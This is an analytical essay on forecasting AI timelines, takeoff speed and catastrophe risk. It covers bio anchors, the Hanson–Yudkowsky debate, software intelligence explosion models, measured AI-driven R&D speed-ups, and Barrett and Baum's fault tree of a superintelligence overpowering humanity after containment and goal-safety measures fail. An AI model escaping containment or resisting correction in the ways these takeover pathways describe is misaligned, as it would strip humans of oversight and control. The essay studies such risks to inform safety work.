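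A deeper problem with treating evolution as evidence is that human existence alone does not show that intelligence is easy to evolve. Anyone who can ask the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> of the planets that have life, the people on that planet would still find that evolution had produced them.

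Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this observer-selection effect. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's own existence is evidence that observers are common, which strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. Some find this suspicious because it settles the question with almost no evidence from the history of life. Under the self-sampling assumption, people instead reason as if they were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist. The details of evolution matter much more on this approach.

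Some of those details are encouraging. Crows, elephants and dolphins evolved fairly sophisticated minds separately from humans. Humans could have existed without clever crows, so the selection effect does not easily account for such animals. This suggests that getting from the first nervous systems to quite clever animals was not extraordinarily hard. It is weaker evidence about how nervous systems arose, or about the last step from clever animals to people.

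Timing provides evidence about the last step. Suppose burglars each have an hour to pick a series of locks, and we hear only from those who succeed. If several of the locks would each usually take far longer than an hour to pick, the successful burglars will on average have about as much time left as they spent on each hard lock. Earth has had about four billion years of evolution and can probably support life for around another billion, which leaves room for only a few extremely unlikely steps. Hanson calculated that if there had been seven, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. The same reasoning makes it very unlikely that more than one such step happened in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but does not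 defeat it.

### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, combined most of these ingredients in the most influential forecast built from parts. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, and compared this with how quickly developers' computing power was growing, adjusted for better algorithms. For the amount required, Cotra took a weighted average of estimates based on several "biological anchors". Some of these started from the computation that a human brain performs, and one, a version of Shulman and Bostrom's calculation, covered all the animals in evolutionary history. Cotra's median date for such an AI was in the early 2050s.

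Critics mostly attacked the anchors, understandably, since counting the operations in the brains of ancient worms seems an odd way to make a forecast. But *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, found that the anchors had done the forecast little harm. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. Cotra was also right that companies would spend enormous sums on computing and that AI would improve fairly predictably as spending grew.

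The serious error was in the rate at which algorithms improve, which Cotra had written was the part of the model she spent the least time on. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computing power needed to match a famous program from 2012 had halved about every 16 months, a gain of nearly 70% a year. She used about 30% for transformative AI, because she reasoned that researchers could not aim at it as directly as at a benchmark. The real figure for leading AI systems was about 200%. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and classifying images had become easy.

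Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this made effective computing power grow 3.6-fold a year in the model, when it actually grew about 10.7-fold. If AI in 2020 still needed a trillion times more effective computing power, getting there would take about 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. Correcting only the figure for algorithms would reduce the 22 years to about 13. Cotra's full model was more complicated, but correcting models of this kind also makes their forecasts earlier. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a version that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, with a median of 2043. John Crox later put in measured growth rates and got 2030.

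Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the model used single values for some of its most important quantities. This made it overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Rayhawk and colleagues had insisted on a probability distribution for every input eleven years earlier.

Yudkowsky made a different objection, that the model left out some routes to AI. He argued that if the existing approach would not produce AI until the 2050s, people would probably find a better one before then. He therefore expected AI sooner than Cotra did, either because deep learning would work quickly or because something would replace it. By early 2026 nothing had replaced deep learning, but he seems to have been right that Cotra's date was too late.

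### The models of 2025 and 2026

Newer forecasting models often start from what AI systems can do rather than how much computation they use. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. It found in 2025 that this task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026 it was close to one working day, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would start seriously improving itself when the task length reached somewhere between a few weeks and a few months.

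Going from one working day to three weeks takes about four doublings, which at the old rate would end in the spring of 2028. Reaching three months takes two more, which would end in the summer of 2029. This range is far narrower than the one for emulation because the trend is so fast, but it also depends on a guess about which task length matters and on the assumption that success on METR's tasks means success at real research. The trend also depends on computing power, which grew exponentially over the same years. If companies cannot keep expanding their data centres at this pace, the doublings may slow, unless AI takes over enough of the research to make up for it.

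Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has praised Cotra's model, according to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*. The project's best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a month-by-month story of the kind that Rayhawk and colleagues distrusted, though its writers published forecasting models alongside it. The vivid story reached many more readers than a set of probability distributions would have, but it led some of them to treat one possible year as the prediction.

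Other researchers have tried to make the links between parts explicit. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, connects computing power, automation and the economy. Investment pays for computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks. This raises output, and some of the extra output goes into more investment. The model therefore calculates spending on AI instead of relying on a separate guess. In some of its simulations, the world reinvests more than a fifth of each year's output in AI. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *Epoch Impact Report 2025* that the model still needs to be calibrated with real-world data before it can produce realistic predictions, so this figure is better read as an illustration.

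Estimates of algorithmic progress have kept rising. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the gain from better training methods and data at about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about sixfold. Over five years, the two rates compound to a 32-fold difference, enough to move a forecast by several years.

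## Estimating how fast AI would improve itself

A date for human-level AI leaves open how long takeoff would last, and nearly every plan for dealing with AI depended on that. If takeoff lasted twenty years, people would live for a long time with systems only slightly more capable than themselves, and engineers and governments could learn from the ones that misbehaved. If it lasted a week, the builders of the first system would need to have got its goals right beforehand, and a lead of a few days over their rivals might become permanent. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, described the worry that the change would be too fast for humans to deliberate about or supervise.

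### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI might suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

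Yudkowsky started from optimisation, by which he meant hitting a small target in a huge space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging a car's atoms would almost never produce something that could travel, but engineers produce such arrangements all the time. Natural selection also hits small targets, though much more slowly. He argued that throughout history, the process doing the optimising had barely changed as its products improved. Cats, for example, did not improve the evolutionary process that produced them, and scientists build on one another's discoveries with much the same brains as the first farmers had. On the rare occasions when a product did improve the process, as sex did for evolution and science did for human thought, optimisation became faster.

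An AI that could rewrite its own code would use each improvement to make further improvements. Yudkowsky compared this to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the labourer's speed is constant, the distance covered grows linearly, but if the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. He expected progress to be flat until the AI reached some threshold and then explosive, which he called "foom". Below the threshold, the AI would be too weak to improve itself usefully, like a chimpanzee trying to redesign its own brain. He also thought a few deep insights into intelligence might be enough to reach the threshold, so a small team could do it.

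One objection is that improvements get harder to find. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had exerted roughly constant pressure on humanity's ancestors, and successive improvements did not seem to have taken exponentially longer. This is some evidence against steeply rising difficulty, but nobody can measure the steps from ape to human in units that would also apply to a program. His argument about Moore's law is more convincing. Chips improve because human engineers work on them, so if the engineers thought a million times faster, chips should improve faster than the old trend. He admitted that such reasoning could show only that progress would speed up, not by how much.

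Hanson replied with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself and plans to emerge once it can dominate most industries. Investors would need a lot of convincing, and Hanson asked why an AI project with the same plan was any more believable. Douglas Engelbart had actually tried something similar. He understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team had publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team did not become radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky objected that a better mouse did very little to improve Engelbart's brain, so the feedback loop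 was far weaker than an AI's would be.

Hanson expected an AI's power to come mostly from content, the many facts and skills it contains, so projects that traded content would outpace one that developed everything alone. He also listed features of an industry that affect how far the best firm gets ahead. The lead tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when winning once makes it easier to win again, and small when firms share standards, buy parts from one another and learn one another's secrets.

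His other main argument came from economic history. Hanson saw long periods of steady growth, interrupted by rare jumps to a much faster rate:

| Way of life | Began about | Economy doubled about every |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 2 million years ago | 225,000 years |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years |
| Whatever comes next | Perhaps within a century | Week to a month |

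The two jumps between the first three rows were about 250-fold and 60-fold. Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by these factors gives a new doubling time of between three weeks and three months, a little slower than Hanson's own range. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, though people often remember Hanson as expecting a slow takeoff. He thought the transition would take a few years at most, but he doubted that one project would grow this fast while the rest of the world stood still.

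Two jumps are very little data, and Hanson put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky complained that the forecast was the same whatever the next big invention turned out to be. He could believe that a series of pills, each adding five IQ points, would reduce the doubling time to about seven years. A doubling time of a month seemed to him far too short for the pills and far too long for a machine that thought millions of times faster than people.

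Hanson in turn doubted Yudkowsky's reading of the past, arguing that if improvements to thinking matter most, they should have caused the great accelerations. Writing did appear at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't thought of farming as a major innovation, and that it mattered to him mainly because it eventually fed cities, where people invented writing. History could not settle the dispute because each side could choose which events counted.

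### Returns and resistance

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, concluded that the underlying disagreement between the two sides was about the return on cognitive reinvestment. Suppose an AI spends a year improving itself and becomes 10% better at thinking. The question is how much it can improve in the next year, when it is more capable but has already used the easiest ideas. He proposed that each side draw a curve of returns against investment and state which curves it thought history had already ruled out.

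MIRI's announcement of the report lists human evolution, Moore's law and computer chess among the evidence that people had used to address the question. In chess, as in machine learning, how quickly returns seem to diminish depends on the units. Exponentially faster computers produced steady gains in rating points, which look like sharply diminishing returns. But every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so the returns were much better when measured in odds. Yudkowsky left the curves as an open problem.

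Bostrom offered a simpler framework in *Superintelligence* the following year. He took the rate at which a system's intelligence improves to be the optimisation power applied to it divided by its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement. Optimisation power is the quantity of skilled effort that goes into making the system better. At first this comes from human programmers. Once the system does most of the work itself, the effort grows with its own ability. If *I* is the system's intelligence, *R* its recalcitrance and *c* a constant, then

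*dI*/*dt* = *cI*/*R*.

What happens next depends on how *R* changes as *I* grows. Take a system that starts at *I* = 1 and is at first improving by 0.1 a year:

| Recalcitrance | Equation | Years to reach 2, 4 and 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to *I* | *dI*/*dt* = 0.1 | 10, 30, 70 | Linear growth |
| Constant | *dI*/*dt* = 0.1*I* | 6.9, 13.9, 20.8 | Exponential growth |
| Proportional to 1/*I* | *dI*/*dt* = 0.1*I*<sup>2</sup> | 5, 7.5, 8.75 | Infinite after 10 years |

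The solution in the bottom row is *I* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*), which grows without limit as *t* approaches 10. In a real system, progress would accelerate until something missing from the equation, such as a physical limit, slowed it down. The three systems start out identical and differ by less than 1.2% after one year, so it is hard to tell from early measurements which row applies.

The equation showed that self-improvement alone is not enough for an intelligence explosion. All three systems improve themselves, but one of them takes longer over each successive doubling. The equation did not settle the argument, because nobody in 2014 had measured recalcitrance or agreed on a unit for intelligence.

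### If software comes last

The constant *c* depends partly on how much hardware there is to run the AI. Many brain-based forecasts assumed that the right software would soon follow the hardware. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined this assumption in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, and Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), which summarizes their talk, gives reasons to doubt it. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and about twenty times as many people worked in computer science, but machines had not become correspondingly more intelligent. Progress may have depended on rare insights that had to come one after another. If so, 10,000 people probably couldn't do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten.

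Suppose the software is ready as soon as a leading project can afford the hardware for one human-level AI. The project can then run only one copy until chips improve. If the software instead takes another fifteen years, and computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, the same money will immediately run about a thousand copies. Shulman and Sandberg called this surplus a hardware overhang. They concluded that someone who expects AI early should expect an intelligence explosion that at first goes only about as fast as Moore's law, while someone who thinks the software will take very long should expect a sudden one. They thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

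A sudden takeoff after decades of disappointment would be the hardest kind to prepare for. Few institutions would keep up expensive precautions against something that seemed unlikely, and whoever made the breakthrough would have little time to make the system safe.

Training a large model today takes far more computing power than running it, so a project with barely enough hardware to train its first AI can still run many copies. The argument that takeoff should start gently, because AI has turned out to need huge amounts of hardware, wrongly assumes that such a project could run only a few. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that the computers needed to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies. There is thus an overhang even when hardware is scarce. It may be smaller than it looks,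 because the first AI to match human experts might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. At that rate, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

### Measuring the returns to research

Eth and Davidson asked what would happen if AI took over all the research on AI software while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. In their simplest model, an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and papers make the software more efficient, so the same computers can run more AI researchers.

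In one version, the first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, the second 6 and the third 18. The work triples each time while the number of researchers only doubles, so progress slows, with the doublings taking 2, 3 and 4.5 months. In the other version, the doublings require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, which take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. If this pattern continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within eight months. Research gets harder in both versions, but an explosion requires only that each doubling take less than twice as much work as the one before.

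A similar number, *r*, can describe real software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research, recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is proportional to *I*<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>. When *r* is 1, recalcitrance is constant and growth is exponential. When *r* is 0.5, recalcitrance is proportional to *I* and growth is linear. When *r* is above 1, recalcitrance falls as the system improves, and progress in the model explodes. So the question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky depends partly on whether *r* is above or below 1, and economists can estimate *r* from past research by humans.

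Eth and Davidson used estimates that Epoch AI made by comparing efficiency gains with the number of researchers in each field. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that trial-and-error learning needs, and 3.5 for solving logic problems. For image recognition, which they considered the most relevant, the plausible range was 0.8 to 2.4. They raised their overall guess to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training.

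They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because computers had also become much faster while human researchers were making this progress, which let the researchers run more and larger experiments. With fixed hardware, a thousand times as many researchers would each get a thousandth of the computing time. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes what is now a central dispute, over how far good thinking can substitute for experiments. Eth and Davidson pointed out that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs and that small experiments can predict the results of big ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

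Training runs that last for months could also slow AI's self-improvement. But if software became 30 times more efficient, developers could use part of the gain to finish training in a third of the time and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective computing power. Eth and Davidson therefore expected training time to delay an intelligence explosion more than prevent it.

A range of 0.5 to 2 includes both linear growth and a runaway explosion, and the adjustments are larger than the distance from either to the threshold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also reports estimates on both sides of 1 for computer vision, trial-and-error learning and language models, and warns that the measures of research inputs and outputs are both poor. Naam is more sceptical in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. He calculated in September 2026 that the feedback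 would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, though he conceded that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

Even a fizzle, in which each doubling takes longer than the last, could be alarming. If software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research, and *r* is 0.7, the following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. If *r* is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Someone with only a few weeks to decide whether to switch a system off would have a hard time in either case. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson guessed that there was about a 60% chance that better software alone would pack more than three years of progress into less than one, but only about a 20% chance that it would pack in more than ten.

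### AI doing AI research

No AI could do research at the time of the 2008 debate, but companies now measure how much of their research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Some of this increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegated.

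The average combines very different results. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) adds that they were still weak at research judgement and planning experiments, and that work which looked finished could contain serious mistakes. These weaknesses matter a great deal for the speed of takeoff, because if people still had to do a tenth of the work, research could go at most ten times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly.

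People also still supply most of the important ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the researchers credited humans with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, some said they had worked out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

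More AI labour has not yet produced a proportional increase in progress at OpenAI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the agents' daily work per researcher had risen elevenfold, from half a working day to 5.7 working days. On OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, its models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 for leading models since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only about 17% higher, although the two figures cover different periods and most of the increase in agent use is too recent to have had its full effect.

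The evidence from Anthropic is stronger. METR spent eleven weeks working with the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the best internal model thought they were about twelve times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) notes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because making individuals faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

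The estimate depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, an acceleration of this size surprised well-informed people. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

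The speed-up doesn't show whether *r* is above 1. When AI joins research that only people used to do, total effort rises sharply, so progress will accelerate for a while even if returns are diminishing fast. Hardware was also growing throughout, so Anthropic's record does not isolate the effect of software. Doublings that kept getting shorter after AI had taken over nearly all the work would be clearer evidence that *r* is above 1, but by then it might be too late for the information to help. Companies could learn something sooner by giving similar research teams different amounts of computing power and AI labour and comparing what they achieve.

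The practical problem Shulman described has already appeared in a mild form. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one year. In August, Anthropic did not believe its models had reached this point, but METR's central estimate for October was almost exactly a twofold speedup.

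### How the two sides have fared

Hanson was right that powerful AI would not appear without warning from a small team with a few deep insights. It took large companies, many small improvements and several years in which the public could watch each model surpass the last. Content mattered as much as he expected, since the models learned most of what they know from text that other people had written. But he thought brain emulation would probably come first, and he trusted the older AI researchers who said that directly programmed AI was many decades away. He also expected content to come from many specialised projects trading with one another. Instead, each leading company trains general-purpose models on as much data as it can get, which is closer to the kind of system Yudkowsky had in mind.

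Yudkowsky was right to treat AI that improves AI as a serious prospect, and to expect old trends to be a poor guide once it arrived. He was wrong about how people would build it, since today's developers do not need a deep understanding of intelligence to train a capable model. His choice between flat and explosive improvement also looks too stark, because Anthropic's models helped to roughly double the company's pace while people were still directing the research. He could reply that his threshold is the point where AI no longer needs those people, and that AI has not reached it yet.

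Some forecasters who expect an explosion soon have relied on AI's test results. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that between June and October 2026 the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than these forecasts implied. This is a good reason to distrust the most precise dates for an explosion, but weaker evidence about *r*, which depends on what happens when AI can also do the untidy parts of research. Hanson's predicted doubling time of a week to a month is untested, because the transition he described has not happened.

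It is also unclear whether one company could pull far ahead of the others. Hanson's argument relied heavily on rivals learning from one another. Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster, so it evidently thinks that leaks matter and is trying to stop them. METR also found that Anthropic was using unreleased models, more capable than its public ones, to develop their successors. UberTool was supposed to keep its best tools for itself in much the same way, but Anthropic also sells its models and has several strong competitors. Those competitors will probably have time to catch up if takeoff is slow, but if software starts doubling every few days, even a secret that lasts a month could be worth more than all the content its rivals could trade.

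## Deciding how worried to be

A person could accept that human-level AI was likely this century and might improve itself quickly, and still not know whether the chance of disaster was one in two or one in two thousand. The early researchers wanted at least a rough number, because AI risk competed with other dangers for attention and money. They also had to decide how much the exact number mattered when humanity might lose everything.

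### Borrowing from reactor engineers

Nuclear engineers had faced a similar problem. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to convince the public that a reactor meltdown was very unlikely, but it had no record of meltdowns to count. In the early 1970s it paid for a three-year, $3 million study led by Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor. People who wanted a probability for an AI catastrophe later cited it as a precedent for estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

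Rasmussen's group used fault trees, diagrams that break an accident down into combinations of smaller failures. Suppose a reactor core melts only if a pipe breaks and both emergency pumps fail. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and each pump fails one time in 100, independently, a meltdown will happen about once in 10 million years. If both pumps also draw power from the same cable, which fails one time in 1,000, meltdowns become about eleven times as frequent. An engineer who draws the tree carefully may notice the cable, but one who overlooks it will get a precise estimate that is far too low.

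*The Reactor Safety Study*, by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes what happened after the NRC inherited the study. Critics attacked the calculations so fiercely that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. The committee praised the method but called some of the calculations indefensible, and complained that the reassuring summary ignored their uncertainty. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he had no reason to think Rasmussen's group had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure they had greatly understated their uncertainty. The NRC disowned the summary. Two months later, in 1979, the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and mistakes by its operators, both of which the study had identified as important dangers.

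Fault trees had been good for finding weak points but much less good for estimating probabilities. AI was also a harder case, because a reactor analyst can look up how often valves stick, but nobody had a list of a superintelligence's parts, let alone their failure rates. The Singularity Institute built a probability model in MATLAB but never published it, so outsiders could not challenge its structure or inputs.

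Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, published a fault tree that outsiders could examine. At the top is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that can overpower humanity. It requires six conditions:

- Machines can become superintelligent by improving themselves.
- Somebody builds a machine that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
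- People's attempts to give the machine safe goals fail.
- The machine does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because estimating them rigorously would have taken far more research.

The structure of the tree may matter more than the missing numbers. Barrett and Baum listed four kinds of safety measure that designers could build in before takeoff, such as goals that stay stable and openness to correction. They could not say whether one successful measure would be enough or whether all four had to work, so they labelled that part of the diagram "AND/OR?". If each measure has an independent 20% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure is 0.16% (0.2<sup>4</sup>) when one success is enough and 59% (1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>) when all four have to work. Two experts who agree on every individual number could therefore give overall estimates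 that differ by a factor of nearly 370.

It is easy to confuse *and* with *or* when combining failure chances. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* the restraints on the resulting superintelligence fail, but in the next sentence they use *and*. With failure chances of 50% and 40%, the first version gives 70% and the second 20%. They presumably meant the second, since a superintelligence whose restraints hold has not overpowered anyone. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) reviewed newer attempts to apply such methods to AI and still found the work fragmented, with only partial quantitative studies.

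### Multiplying the steps

A simpler calculation uses only the claims that Muehlhauser and Salamon defended. Suppose there is an 80% chance of human-level AI this century, a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion then follows, and a 40% chance that people lose control if it does. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16. The numbers are only illustrative, but none is absurd, and a 16% chance of losing control would be alarming.

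If someone doubts that there will be an explosion and lowers the second number to 10%, the total falls to about 3%. But this assumes that AI is dangerous only if there is an explosion. In an early Open Philanthropy review of the subject, Dario Amodei, an adviser to the organisation who later co-founded Anthropic, suggested another way AI could be dangerous. If one country expects a rival to gain a military advantage from advanced AI, this could destabilise nuclear deterrence even if AI improves gradually.

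Suppose human-level AI without an explosion has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe by some such route. The doubter's estimate of the total risk becomes 0.8 × (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 10%, and the original estimate rises from 16% to 20%. Doubting the explosion now roughly halves the estimate, whereas it cut it by four-fifths when the explosion was the only route considered.

Calculations like this can be wrong in either direction. Someone telling a vivid story usually includes too few uncertain steps, which makes the estimate too high. For example, "people lose control" leaves out two later steps, that the machine does something terrible and that nobody can undo the damage. If these have a combined chance of 50%, the 16% for the first route falls to 8%.

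The opposite mistake is to divide one route into so many supposedly necessary steps that multiplying their probabilities gives a tiny number. Yudkowsky later called this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples was the forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had imagined six stages and given Trump even odds of surviving each. But a candidate who gets through three stages has shown that he is stronger than the forecaster thought, so his odds at the fourth should be better than even.

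In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates used a statistical model to study the effect of being unsure how probable each link is. Suppose disaster requires three links to hold, and each has a true probability of either 90% or 10%, with no way to tell which. The average is 50% per link, so the overall risk is 12.5%. But one weak link is enough to make disaster unlikely. In one case out of eight, all the links are strong and the risk is 73%, while in half of the cases it is below 1%. Someone who has to act today should still use 12.5%, but someone who has time has a strong reason to study the links first, because the true risk is probably much higher or much lower than the average.

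### What humanity could lose

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) tried to estimate how many future lives would be lost in a catastrophe. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and that an advanced civilisation could build computers around each star performing 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second. If simulating a human mind takes 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, these computers could support 10<sup>38</sup> people at a time. A more cautious estimate counts only biological humans, with ten billion around each star, for a total of 10<sup>23</sup>. Even on that estimate, over ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling the supercluster.

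Bostrom concluded from this that utilitarians who want to maximise total wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", rather than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can realistically hasten or delay settlement only by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, one percentage point of extra risk loses as much expected value as ten million years of delay.

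The conclusion changes for someone who cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, the loss from extinction would be perhaps 40 years of life, on average, for each of the six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom thought this would be terrible, but comparable to the losses from poverty and disease. Someone who holds this view might also want technology to advance quickly, in the hope that people alive today could live long enough to benefit. So two people with the same estimate of the danger could reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept for faster progress.

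Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) turned this into a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He showed that the argument doesn't require space travel. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, is then worth 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people.

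Bostrom offered maxipok as a guide, not an absolute principle, but it may be a poor guide even for people who care mostly about the distant future. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently make society more authoritarian, reducing the value of the future by 5%. Following maxipok would mean choosing the government, even though the expected value of the future would be 95% of its full value with the government and 99% without it.

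Bostrom's defence was that likely futures are mostly either very good or very bad, so improving a future that is already acceptable matters little. Forethought doubts this, partly because a permanent dictator could choose almost any future between the best and the worst. The doubt seems right, and it matters for AI because people might keep control of AI and still use it to make a mediocre political order permanent.

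### When the numbers are too large

Arguments with numbers this big can justify almost anything. In a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people unless he gets it. However unlikely his story is, he can always name a number large enough that a simple calculation favours paying. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, warned against "Pascal's scams", movements that ask people to worry about very improbable events with enormous consequences.

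The Singularity Institute had invited this comparison. In a talk on the value of work on AI risk, Salamon showed a slide with an estimate that $100 of funding would save about 800 lives. She told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, but said the bargain seemed robust. She later wrote that the issue looked more complicated than she had thought in 2009, and that she would not call any particular calculation robust.

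Karnofsky set out the general objection in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He argued that people should trust a rough estimate less than a well-supported one, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, applied this principle by giving every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored about 3.97, while one with a hundred scored 4.88.

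To apply the idea to charity, Karnofsky asked Amodei to work out the mathematics. Suppose experience suggests that the value of an action follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody then estimates that a particular action is worth *X*, but so roughly that the error has a standard deviation of *X* too. Bayes's rule weights each source of information by how precise it is, and the best estimate becomes

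*X*/(*X*<sup>2</sup> + 1).

A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Past a certain point, a larger threat is less reason to pay the mugger.

This result depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes it practically impossible for any action to be a hundred times as good as an ordinary good one. Some actions, such as eradicating smallpox, seem to have been at least that good. If the *logarithm* of an action's value follows a bell curve instead, and the estimate is as uncertain as the prior belief, an action claimed to be worth a million times the typical value should be expected to be worth about a thousand times as much. Extravagant claims then deserve a severe discount, but larger claims can still count for more than smaller ones. Karnofsky said that he trusted his intuitions more than this framework, and some of them don't depend on it.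 For example, a donor who always follows the highest estimate gives charities a reason to hide details that would lower their estimates.

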